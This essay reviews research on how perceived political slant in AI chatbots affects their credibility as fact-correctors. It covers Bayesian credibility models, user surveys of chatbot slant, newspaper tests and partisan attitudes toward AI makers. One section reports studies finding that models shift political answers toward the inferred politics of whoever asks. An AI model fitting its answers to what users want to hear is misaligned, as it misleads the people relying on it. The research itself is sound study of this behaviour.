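# Perceived political bias of AI assistants and their credibility as correctors

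## Why the perceived politics of a source can change what a correction does

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether tax cuts pay for themselves, as politicians in the voter's party often claim. The chatbot says the claim is false and explains why. But the voter sees the chatbot as aligned with the other party, and so has a reason unrelated to taxes to discount the reply.

Researchers want to know how often people see AI assistants as politically biased and how much this weakens the assistants' corrections. The question now has practical importance. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes how social media companies have moved away from human fact-checkers and put chatbots on their platforms instead. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. Over the same period, American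 politicians have begun to treat chatbots as a partisan issue. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have objected that AI systems may reproduce the group biases in human-made data. Most earlier experiments on how well chatbots persuade left out this conflict, so they may overstate how persuasive a chatbot is once people have picked sides about it.

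### Terms

A *correction* is a message telling someone that a factual claim they believe or have encountered is false, or that a claim they doubt is actually true. It may or may not include evidence.

An assistant's *perceived slant* is the political direction people see in its answers, which can differ from its *measured slant*, the direction a researcher's test assigns to them. Someone who has heard for years that AI is woke may see a slant in answers that a test scores as centrist, and people may see a clearly slanted model as fair if they share its politics.

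*Perceived allegiance* is the party or camp that people think a source serves. It is broader than perceived slant, and people can infer it from the source's answers, name or owner, the outlets it cites, or what politicians say about it. A voter can therefore have a firm view of a chatbot's allegiance without reading any of its answers. The *in-party* is the party a person belongs to or leans towards, and the *out-party* is the one they oppose. A chatbot, headline or cited source is *congruent* when it is on the person's political side and *incongruent* when it is on the opposite side.

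### What makes a source credible

*Source credibility* is how far a listener takes a source to be competent, honest and unbiased. The standard account began with the first two. The Yale psychologists Hovland, Janis and Kelley argued in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953) that credibility depends on expertise, the capacity to produce valid information, and on trustworthiness, which concerns the source's motives and honesty.

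Bias doesn't fit neatly under either expertise or trustworthiness. A father judging a school music contest in which his daughter plays may know music well and give his honest opinion, but the other parents would still want to adjust for his relationship to her. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) argues that perceived bias is distinct from perceived untrustworthiness and has its own effects on credibility and persuasion, and that some earlier researchers may have confused the two. Older work had already separated bias from expertise. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979), people judged the value of hypothetical used cars from estimates by sources who differed in mechanical knowledge and who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral.

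The distinction between dishonesty and bias matters for chatbots because most people can discount a chatbot without believing that it lies. They may think it competent and sincere (so far as the word applies) and still suspect that it learned from lopsided material. A company that assures these users of its good intentions is responding to a charge of dishonesty and leaves their concern about bias unanswered.

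Bias also differs from plain unreliability in having a direction. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) illustrates this with a politician who keeps defending party policies that you know to have been disastrous. You would still expect the politician to praise a party policy that you know to have succeeded, because it is their party's. If you had merely concluded that the politician is usually wrong, you would expect them to condemn it. In the same way, a person who thinks a chatbot leans left has reason to doubt it when it rejects a Republican claim and much less reason when it rejects a Democratic one.

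### Discounting as sound reasoning

One explanation of the voter's resistance credits the voter with perfectly good reasoning from a belief about the source. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how. In terms of odds it reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the chatbot says "false" if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it says "false" if the claim is true. Suppose the voter begins 70% sure that the claim is true. The odds that it is false are then 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43 to 1. If the voter thinks the chatbot is a neutral source that calls 90% of false claims and 10% of true claims false, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds that the claim is false rise to about 3.86 to 1, and the voter's belief in the claim drops from 70% to about 21%.

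Now keep the message and the starting belief fixed, and change only what the voter thinks of the source.

| How the voter sees the chatbot | Chance it says "false" if the claim is false | Chance it says "false" if the claim is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.21 |
| Hostile to the voter's party | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
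| Friendly to the voter's party | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.07 |

The voter expects the hostile chatbot to catch slightly more false claims than the neutral one. But the voter also expects it to call a true claim false with probability 0.60, so its verdict of "false" is weak evidence. The voter expects the friendly chatbot to miss many false claims, but to call a true claim false so rarely that its verdict of "false" is close to decisive.

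Young and de-Wit build a formal model on this logic. In their model an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a fully biased source says whatever suits its side regardless of the facts. Give the source an 80% chance of being an expert. If it is impartial, it reaches the right verdict with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is the neutral chatbot above. Let *b* be the probability, in the voter's eyes, that the source is biased against the claim. The voter then expects to hear "false" with probability *b* + 0.9(1 − *b*) if the claim is false, and *b* + 0.1(1 − *b*) if it is true. Starting again from a belief of 0.70:

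| Suspected chance of bias against the claim (*b*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

A one-in-ten suspicion of bias already removes about a quarter of the correction's effect, whereas going from 0.90 to complete certainty removes almost nothing, because so little of the effect is left. People who come to a chatbot with the *machine heuristic*, the rule of thumb that a machine is more objective than a person, start near the top of the table, so they have the most effect to lose.

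The friendly chatbot is a harder case. If the voter is sure which way a source leans, and the source speaks against that lean, its testimony has the same weight in the model as a neutral source's, because the factor (1 − *b*) appears in both probabilities and cancels, leaving a ratio of 9. The ratio of 30 in the earlier table also assumes that a friend of the party takes special care before calling one of its claims false. This seems plausible enough for a human ally with something to lose, but it is less clear whether people think of a chatbot that way.

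Young and de-Wit tested the model on British participants in two experiments. In one, 145 people (after exclusions) read six short dialogues in which James tells Anne what someone has said about a new government policy. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and was pro-government, anti-government or neutral. Participants then estimated what Anne should now believe. The model's predictions correlated at 0.61 with individual answers and explained about 95% of the variation in average answers across conditions. As predicted, sources were more persuasive when they spoke against their own lean than when they spoke in line with it. For the construction worker, though not for the institute head, participants even gave testimony against the lean slightly more weight than neutral testimony. This is slight evidence for the 30, but only one of the two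 differences was statistically significant, and Young and de-Wit are inclined to attribute the mismatch to noise.

These results are limited evidence about real partisans. The country was fictional and participants reasoned on behalf of a character, because Young and de-Wit wanted to test whether people can reason this way when party loyalty isn't involved. The first experiment also excluded 30% of its recruits for failing memory checks, although including them lowered the correlation only to 0.54. People therefore seem able to discount a biased source in roughly the right way when they have nothing at stake, but it remains unclear what they do when their own party is being criticized.

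### How a correction changes the view of the corrector

So far the example has held the voter's opinion of the chatbot fixed. In practice that opinion also changes, because a surprising answer is evidence about whoever gave it. The same answer therefore makes the chatbot look more biased to a voter it corrects than to one it agrees with. Take a voter who is 70% sure of the claim and thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is biased against it. A biased chatbot would certainly say "false". Given what the voter believes about the claim, an impartial one would say so with probability 0.34. On hearing "false", the voter should raise the probability of bias from 0.50 to about 0.75. A voter who was only 30% sure of the claim should raise it to about 0.60.

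In their second experiment, Young and de-Wit looked for this with 724 participants and an invented newspaper, *The Enquirer*, whose headline about a tax policy either matched or contradicted the findings of neutral experts. Participants thought the newspaper more biased when its headline contradicted the evidence, and their judgements moved more sharply than the model predicted. The model was poor at predicting how strongly biased participants thought the newspaper was (a correlation of 0.16 with their answers), but much better at predicting which side they thought it was on (0.58). The newspaper also benefited when its second headline, on crime policy, favoured the opposite side from the first. Participants then moved about 11 points further on a 100-point scale than when both headlines favoured the same side. An assistant that people have seen correcting both parties might gain credibility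 in the same way.

Small errors in judging sources can grow over many encounters. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who never learn the true answers and so judge each source by how well it agrees with their own reasoning, which they wrongly take to be unbiased. A person's own reasoning about, say, global warming is weak evidence, so it agrees only loosely with even a perfectly accurate source. A slight political tilt in that reasoning can then make a slanted source look more accurate than a neutral one. Such people may come to trust an unreliable source that shares their politics over an accurate neutral one, and reading widely does not necessarily correct this. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that an accurate chatbot may not gain a reputation for neutrality simply by being right.

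### Resistance as identity protection

The other main explanation concerns the listener's motives. *Identity-protective cognition* means judging evidence by whether accepting it would threaten one's standing in one's group. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, points out that an ordinary citizen's belief about climate change or gun laws has practically no influence on the climate or the law, but can greatly affect their relationships with friends, family and fellow party members. When a factual position has come to signal group membership, holding on to it can be sensible for the individual, even if it is a poor way to find the truth.

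In Bayesian terms, such a person still multiplies their prior odds by a likelihood ratio. But they unknowingly base that ratio on how well the conclusion suits their group, rather than on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were false than if it were true. Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people weigh new evidence by how well it fits what they already believe. The two usually look alike because group loyalty also shaped the earlier beliefs.

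In one experiment Kahan describes, participants saw profiles of highly qualified scientists, such as an MIT meteorology professor who belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, and rated whether each was an expert on a disputed risk. The researchers varied only the position they attributed to the scientist. Participants tended to recognise the expertise of scientists who agreed with their own cultural group and to doubt the expertise of those who did not. They were judging credibility partly by the scientist's conclusion. A voter who calls a chatbot biased after an unwelcome answer may be doing the same thing.

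Another experiment gives more direct evidence about motive. People with strong pro-market views rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that might spare businesses new limits on emissions. People with anti-market views rated the same evidence as weaker after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for tighter limits. The source and quality of the evidence had not changed, so someone who weighed only those would have no obvious reason to respond this way.

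*Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) argues that people more readily accept misinformation, and more readily resist its correction, when the misinformation affirms their identity. They would presumably resist even more if the correction came from a chatbot they associate with the opposing party. A voter who accepts such a chatbot's correction about taxes also concedes the point to an opponent, whereas a correction from the voter's own party can be accepted with less risk of seeming disloyal.

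### Telling the two explanations apart

Distrust and motivated reasoning both predict that a chatbot seen as politically hostile will change fewer minds, so a small change of mind cannot show which explanation is right. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, raise this problem with much of the research on climate opinion. A person who wants the truth but distrusts scientists will reject a scientific report, and so will a person who wants to keep disbelieving in climate change. The difference matters because the distrustful person needs a source that meets their standards, while the motivated person needs a reason to want a different conclusion, or at least to mind it less.

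The best way to tell whether people are discounting a source or protecting an identity is to look at how they resist its correction. Somebody who simply discounts the source has no need to argue, and can write a short reply and keep their belief more or less intact. Protecting an identity requires finding a flaw in the evidence or offering a counterexample, which should make replies longer and more combative. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* summarises a corresponding older finding from persuasion research that people who make little effort judge a message by its source's attributes, while for people who think hard the same attributes can affect how they process the arguments themselves. DiGiuseppe and Robison applied this contrast to chatbots and found that people who had read their strongest warning of bias wrote more and argued more.

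That evidence leans towards identity protection, but I would not call it decisive either way from the transcript alone, because an honest sceptic who suspects a source is slanted might also question it closely.

Another test depends on which party favours the claim. Suppose the voter holds a false belief that the out-party favours. If a chatbot that serves the out-party corrects this belief, the correction goes against the chatbot's lean, so a voter who reasons soundly should give it at least as much weight as a neutral one. Identity protection gives the voter no reason for extra trust, and the voter may still dislike losing an argument to an opponent.

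### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who believe an AI must look neutral for its corrections to work may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The boldest claim is that corrections do nothing unless the source is perceived as neutral. In Bayesian terms, this requires a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning the voter thinks the chatbot is equally likely to say "false" whether the claim is true or false. Any other ratio would change the voter's belief. In Young and de-Wit's model, the ratio is 1 only when the voter is certain that the source is biased or certain that it knows nothing, and a correction still has a small effect on a voter who is 90% sure of the bias. The ratio can also be below 1, in which case the correction would backfire. Druckman and McGrath mention that a listener who thinks the speaker is knowledgeable but opposed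 to the listener's interests may sensibly conclude the opposite of what the speaker says.

A weaker claim is that corrections change beliefs less when people see the source as slanted. This loss can be measured as *attenuation*, the share of a correction's effect that is lost under some condition, such as a warning of bias. In the worked example, which uses invented inputs, the hostile chatbot lowers belief by about 0.10 and the neutral one by 0.49, an attenuation of roughly 79%. In real conversations, DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning produced an attenuation of 28%, and He and colleagues found that even incongruent chatbots shifted trust in headlines. Both results are evidence against the stronger claim that such corrections do nothing.

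The remaining claim is that corrections work unequally across parties, which does not follow from attenuation alone. If Democrats and Republicans each put the chance of hostile bias at 0.25, a correction lowers a belief of 0.70 to 0.45 in both parties. The correction is weaker than it would be if nobody suspected bias, but it works equally well in each party. If one party instead puts the chance at 0.50 and the other at zero, the same correction lowers the belief to 0.57 in the first party and 0.21 in the second. A chatbot with a known allegiance could correct its own supporters more effectively than a neutral one, so the case for neutrality is strongest where a single assistant has to serve everybody.

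However, people who trust a correction equally can still change their beliefs by different amounts. Kahan imagines a Democrat and a Republican who read the same climate study and both treat it as three times more consistent with human-caused warming than with the alternative. The Democrat's belief in human-caused warming rises from 33% to 60%, while the Republican's rises from 1% to 3%. They gave the evidence identical weight, but in a survey that counted only how many people in each party had changed their minds, the study would appear to have worked on Democrats and failed on Republicans. To show that perceived slant changes how much weight people give a correction, researchers have to compare people who started with similar beliefs or estimate the weight each person gave it.

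## Ten thousand Americans rate the slant of chatbot answers

The worked examples above used an invented figure for the voter's suspicion of bias. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, reports a related measure of how slanted Americans find chatbots' answers to political questions. The researchers put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected 180,126 judgments of the answers from 10,007 people in the United States. On average, these people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and many of the Democrats among them agreed.

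Other researchers had given chatbots political quizzes and scored the results. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports Hall's objection that such tests don't resemble how people really use these tools. A simpler reason to ask readers is that people who distrust a chatbot are reacting to the slant they see in it, and have probably never looked up its quiz score.

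### From pairs of answers to a slant score

The questions covered prominent disputes in American politics, such as gun control, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, transgender rights and defunding the police. The researchers also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of their suggestions. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) gives two examples of the wording, one on whether the United States should enact additional tariffs on foreign goods or not, and one on whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is.

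Readers compared the answers in pairs. They didn't know which model had written which, Westwood's group explains in the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that readers said whether one answer was more biased than the other, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these judgments into a score for each model, with negative numbers for a slant towards Democrats.

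OpenAI's model o3, for example, scored −0.17. The simplest coding that fits Grimmer's description counts a verdict of Democratic slant as −1, no slant as 0 and Republican slant as +1. On that coding, o3 received 17 more verdicts of Democratic slant than of Republican slant for every hundred verdicts. If 30 in a hundred were Democratic, 13 Republican and 57 no slant, the model would get this score and could count as "perceived as left-leaning" even though most verdicts found no slant.

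A score near zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that few people saw a slant or that many did but disagreed about its direction. In the second case, many readers would think the model was biased against them despite its neutral average.

The sample was large enough to score individual topics. Each person made 18 judgments on average, which gives about 250 for each of the 720 combinations of 24 models and 30 questions. With the split in the example above, sampling error would be about 0.08 in either direction. A topic with a small tilt could easily fall within that range and count as unslanted, but with a larger sample it might have counted as left-leaning.

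### Results by model, topic and party

OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Elon Musk's company xAI came second, although it advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Grimmer told Fox Business that every model's estimate fell at least slightly to the left. A few were too close to zero to rule out chance, which is why some accounts of the study mention bias in "all" models and others in "nearly all".

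Published counts of the left-leaning topics differ because they count different things:

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | Questions on which readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning |
| 24 of 30 | Topics on which readers saw one "widely used" model, unnamed in the paper's abstract, as left-leaning |
| 27 of 30 | Topics on which readers saw o3 as left-leaning (they saw no slant on the other three) |

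The unnamed model is probably not o3, which had been out for about a month and was available only to paying ChatGPT customers. At the other end of the range, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Readers saw its answers as left-leaning on six topics, right-leaning on three and unslanted on 21.

When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued that abolition is fairer and respects the value of human life. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning. Hall adds in *AI's Political Architecture* that an answer from Gemini to the same question scored as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. Readers could think the Alibaba model slanted without finding a factual error, because it took a side and left out the other side's reasons.

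Republicans saw a stronger leftward slant than Democrats did, but the parties largely agreed on its direction. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in seven. These counts don't show how strong a slant each party saw. If Republicans gave a company −0.30 and Democrats gave it −0.10, for example, both parties would still put it on the left.

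Hall reports a similar pattern in a later round of the major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again rated every model further left than Democrats did, and Democrats still saw a left slant in three of the five. By then readers placed Musk's chatbot Grok furthest left, and Gemini was the only major model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning.

I think the Democrats' ratings are the most informative part of the study. Many Democrats said the answers leaned left, but if readers had only been calling the other side's answers biased, Democrats should have rated left-leaning answers as neutral or even slightly conservative. Their ratings don't necessarily mean they distrusted the answers as much as Republicans did, since a Democrat can notice that an answer leans left and be happy with it.

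Democrats rated left-leaning answers higher in quality than Republicans did, and Republicans rated right-leaning answers higher than Democrats did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest. This is some evidence against the idea that people mainly want a chatbot on their own side, but it isn't decisive, because readers who liked an answer may have been slower to call it slanted. The same researchers also found that instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant readers saw.

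### Slanted opinions and factual corrections

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall write that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve. Two people can agree on every fact about executions, for example, and still disagree about whether the state should carry them out. The researchers do not believe their readers mistook objective information for political slant. Corrections, unlike most of these topics, concern matters of fact.

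The study therefore gives no estimate of how many Republicans would see bias in a plain statement that a tax cut had failed to pay for itself. Hall told Harrison that he and his colleagues planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. He thought people might see bias even in a tone of simply giving them the facts.

The slant people see in a chatbot's opinions could still indirectly affect whether they believe its corrections. If a Republican asks about guns and the death penalty and gets one-sided answers to both, they may conclude that the chatbot is biased toward the Democrats and remember this when it corrects a claim about taxes. This seems likely to me, but the study had people rate separate answers and did not test whether a slanted answer made them distrust a later correction.

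Readers didn't know which model had written each answer, so the slant they reported must have come from the text or from their own preconceptions about the subject, not from OpenAI's reputation or Grok's owner. In ordinary life people know which chatbot they are using, so the ratings leave out any part of perceived allegiance that comes from the chatbot's name or owner.

The task may also have made readers more alert to bias than they usually are. Someone who has to say which of two answers is more biased will look for bias, and may notice that one answer omits an argument because the other includes it. Chatbot users normally see only one answer and aren't asked to judge its bias.

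### The Washington Post's test of newer models

By 2026 the companies had replaced most of the models in the original study. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put questions from the same research to six newer models. A reporter marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The test therefore measured the slant of the answers but not how Republicans and Democrats perceived it.

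The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers in which each of six models gave only left-leaning arguments. It was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

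The *Post* asked each question five times to check that the results were stable, and they were. But it required the models to answer in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, repeats the test on two of the models, then removes the restrictions one at a time. With the original instructions, its results were close to the *Post*'s. The later rows of this table show that the one-sided answers quickly disappeared as the restrictions were removed.

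| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the instructions or the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

"Fringe questions" are ones on which the parties don't really divide. One example is whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. A model that answers no is scored as left-leaning, although most Republicans would give the same answer. The study used only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

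Schaul says that for the 2025 ratings, Westwood and his colleagues gave their models the same instructions as the *Post* did, except that they allowed longer answers. The instructions told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not give "the essay" a title. The LessWrong author suspects that the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side, although the differences in that part of the experiment were within the margin of error. If the older models responded to these instructions as GPT-5.5 did, the 10,007 readers saw more one-sided answers than people get in ordinary chats.

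But an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. When the LessWrong author scored the answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, as did 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. So the *Post* seems to have been right that some chatbots lean left, but to have exaggerated how often they ignore conservative arguments.

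Two other AI models gave the stricter scores, and the author checked a sample by hand. These scores are a poor substitute for ratings by human readers. Hall says in *AI's Political Architecture* that AI graders often disagree with ordinary Americans about how slanted an answer is. He makes the same complaint about bias tests published by OpenAI and Anthropic, which each company graded with its own models.

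### Models that adapt to the person asking

Both the *Post* and the 2025 study used answers that models had written for no specified user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the answers change when the user has a stated political identity. *Sycophancy* here means a model's tendency to fit its answers to the views it attributes to the user. In April 2026 they gave six models two well-known political quizzes and many Pew Research Center survey questions for which they had Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

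Törnberg and Schimmel focused on the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most. In one condition, they gave the model only the question. In the others, the asker first claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view. They then compared the model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the models answered more like Democrats |
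|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the paper's main measure, the conservative identity moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one did. This is partly because a model that already answers like a Democrat three-quarters of the time can't move much further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel think that the models treat an unidentified questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When no identity was stated, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive questioner and 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, the models nearly always described the likely questioner as a researcher, a pollster or an academic. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a standard audit partly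 measures how a model adapts its answers to the academic it assumes is asking.

The experiment is convincing about what happens when people announce their politics, but less so about why the models lean left by default. In a smaller test, Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American taking a survey, a retiree or a student doing civics homework. The answers moved right by about 0.03 for the first two and hardly at all for the student, compared with 0.47 when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican. Replacing the imagined professor with an ordinary citizen therefore left nearly all of the lean in place. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean is real under the usual prompts.

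There is also some doubt about what the partisan sentence does, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" might work partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel agree that this probably plays some part, but argue that it can't explain the whole shift, because the models that began furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). I don't put much weight on that correlation because it rests on only six models, and each model's starting score enters into both quantities being compared.

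Even so, the result limits what we can infer from the 2025 ratings about a Republican's everyday experience. Republicans who have mentioned their politics to a chatbot may get more conservative answers than the ones readers rated, and so may see less slant. A separate and more worrying question is whether a model's factual corrections would also shift toward the user's politics.

### Why measured and perceived slant can differ

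Measured slant depends heavily on the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and found that they generally agreed most with parties of the left. He then asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 Swiss referenda, using the government's summaries. Among the eight models he could compare across both tests, agreement shifted towards the centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Replacing a four-point scale with yes or no may explain some of the drop in agreement with the left, but Barmettler argues that it does not explain the shift towards the centrist parties.

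Perceived slant depends on the reader as well as the answer. A researcher has to decide in advance which positions count as left and right, so an answer gets the same score no matter who runs the test. Readers are more likely to judge an answer against what seems normal to them, which helps explain why Republicans and Democrats can see different amounts of slant in the same words. A Republican who opposes wars of conquest is unlikely to feel that a chatbot is attacking conservatives when it also opposes such wars, even though the *Post*'s test scores that answer as left-leaning.

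The political meaning of a position also changes over time. According to the LessWrong post, most Republicans used to be proud critics of tariffs, but a test based on the party's current positions counts such criticism as left-leaning. A Republican who still opposes tariffs may see nothing partisan in a chatbot's criticism of them, while a newer supporter of the party may take it as evidence that the chatbot is against Trump.

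Perhaps the clearest case is Grok, which Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that they generally did not change as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one exception. Yet in the summer of 2025, readers who did not know the answers were Grok's rated them the most left-leaning of all, although someone who knew only that Grok belonged to Musk would probably have guessed the opposite.

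## What Americans of each party think of named chatbots and their makers

Unlike the readers in the blind ratings, people who use Grok usually know that Musk owns it, and many have heard him talk about its politics. In July 2025 Musk wrote that he was "working on fixing" Grok's tendency to be too "woke". The public can tell which side an owner is on from a promise like that, whether or not the chatbot's answers change.

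*The New York Times* asked Grok questions from an ideology survey over time, and FlowingData (2025) summarises the results. By July 11, updates from Musk's company xAI had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

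Tests of Grok's political leaning still give conflicting results. According to Hvylya, a *Financial Times* analysis found that Grok nudges most users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge them towards the centre-left. But The Decoder reports that Grok leaned left more often than not in the *Post*'s June 2026 test. Few people are likely to follow these comparisons, and most don't use Grok. About one in ten adults or fewer use it, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) on a Pew Research Center survey. Many people with an opinion of Grok's politics have therefore probably formed it from news about Musk.

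Other companies have advertised a political position. Brookings describes Gab AI and Truth Search as chatbots that conservative social media companies built to counter the liberal bias of mainstream ones. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it claimed that the big models all lean left and described Llama 4's lean as "comparable to Grok". A writer in The New Republic called this a surrender to conservative pressure. Meta's announcement could make Republicans trust Llama 4 more and Democrats trust it less, even if they had never used it.

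### Attacks from the right and the left

Conservatives mainly complain about chatbots' answers. Besides the general charge of "woke AI", Fox News has reported their more specific complaint that chatbots rely on left-wing media. Fox asked chatbots about old Reddit posts by Graham Platner, a Democratic politician from Maine. The first source ChatGPT used was a local newspaper article behind a paywall. Claude mentioned that Platner had once written that he had "become a communist" and cited an earlier Fox report in which he insisted it was a joke, but it left out his more recent controversies. Fox also pointed to a deal that lets OpenAI train ChatGPT on the archives of *The Atlantic*, which Fox calls a liberal magazine. By this argument, the outlets a chatbot cites and the publishers its maker pays are evidence of its political bias.

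In October 2025, the research organisation CNTI interviewed a few dozen chatbot users in the United States and India, who generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, discusses these interviews and thinks that the users' trust in chatbots is misplaced and that they may not recognise the slant. Such a small sample from two countries can't show how common this trust is among Americans, but it does suggest that years of talk about "woke AI" have not reached or persuaded everybody.

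On the left, the best-known campaign is QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it when public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund. On its website, the campaign accuses OpenAI's leaders of "cozying up to Trump". Futurism reports that the immigration agency ICE uses a recruitment tool that runs on ChatGPT, and describes a freelance software developer who cancelled his $20-a-month subscription because of Brockman's donation.

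The donations were personal, and Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself has given nothing to such funds. By the QuitGPT campaign's own count, 700,000 people have pledged to cancel, but a pledge doesn't show that someone had a subscription or ended it.

QuitGPT's complaints are mostly about OpenAI's leaders and customers. A Democrat can agree with all of them and still think ChatGPT is right about tax cuts, whereas someone who believes AI is "woke" has a direct reason to doubt ChatGPT's corrections. The boycott may also limit corrections because ChatGPT cannot correct people who have stopped using it. Schaul reports that Trump's order requiring "neutral, nonpartisan tools" made some Democrats fear that AI's answers could start tilting to the right.

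A company can also acquire a political reputation through a dispute with the government. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A Republican who knew only about this dispute might well see Claude as the product of a political opponent.

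### Liking AI, trusting it and thinking it takes a side

Most polls ask whether people like or trust AI, which doesn't show whether they think it is politically biased. A Democrat who expects AI to destroy jobs may dislike ChatGPT but consider its political answers fair. A Republican may admire OpenAI as a successful American company and still expect ChatGPT to favor liberal views.

The main recent sources on Americans' attitudes to AI and its makers are the Axios Harris Poll, published by Axios in May 2026, and the Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from February 17 to 23. A June 2026 poll for the news service The Center Square, described in Power 107's *Poll*, asked 2,585 people whether they trusted AI for "accurate and unbiased" information about politics. Of these polls, only the April 2024 survey of 1,020 adults in *AI & Politics '24* (Rainie and Husser, 2024) asked separately about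 the direction of bias.

| Source | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 44% | 35% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | AI will have a negative effect on society over 20 years | 37% | 43% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% |
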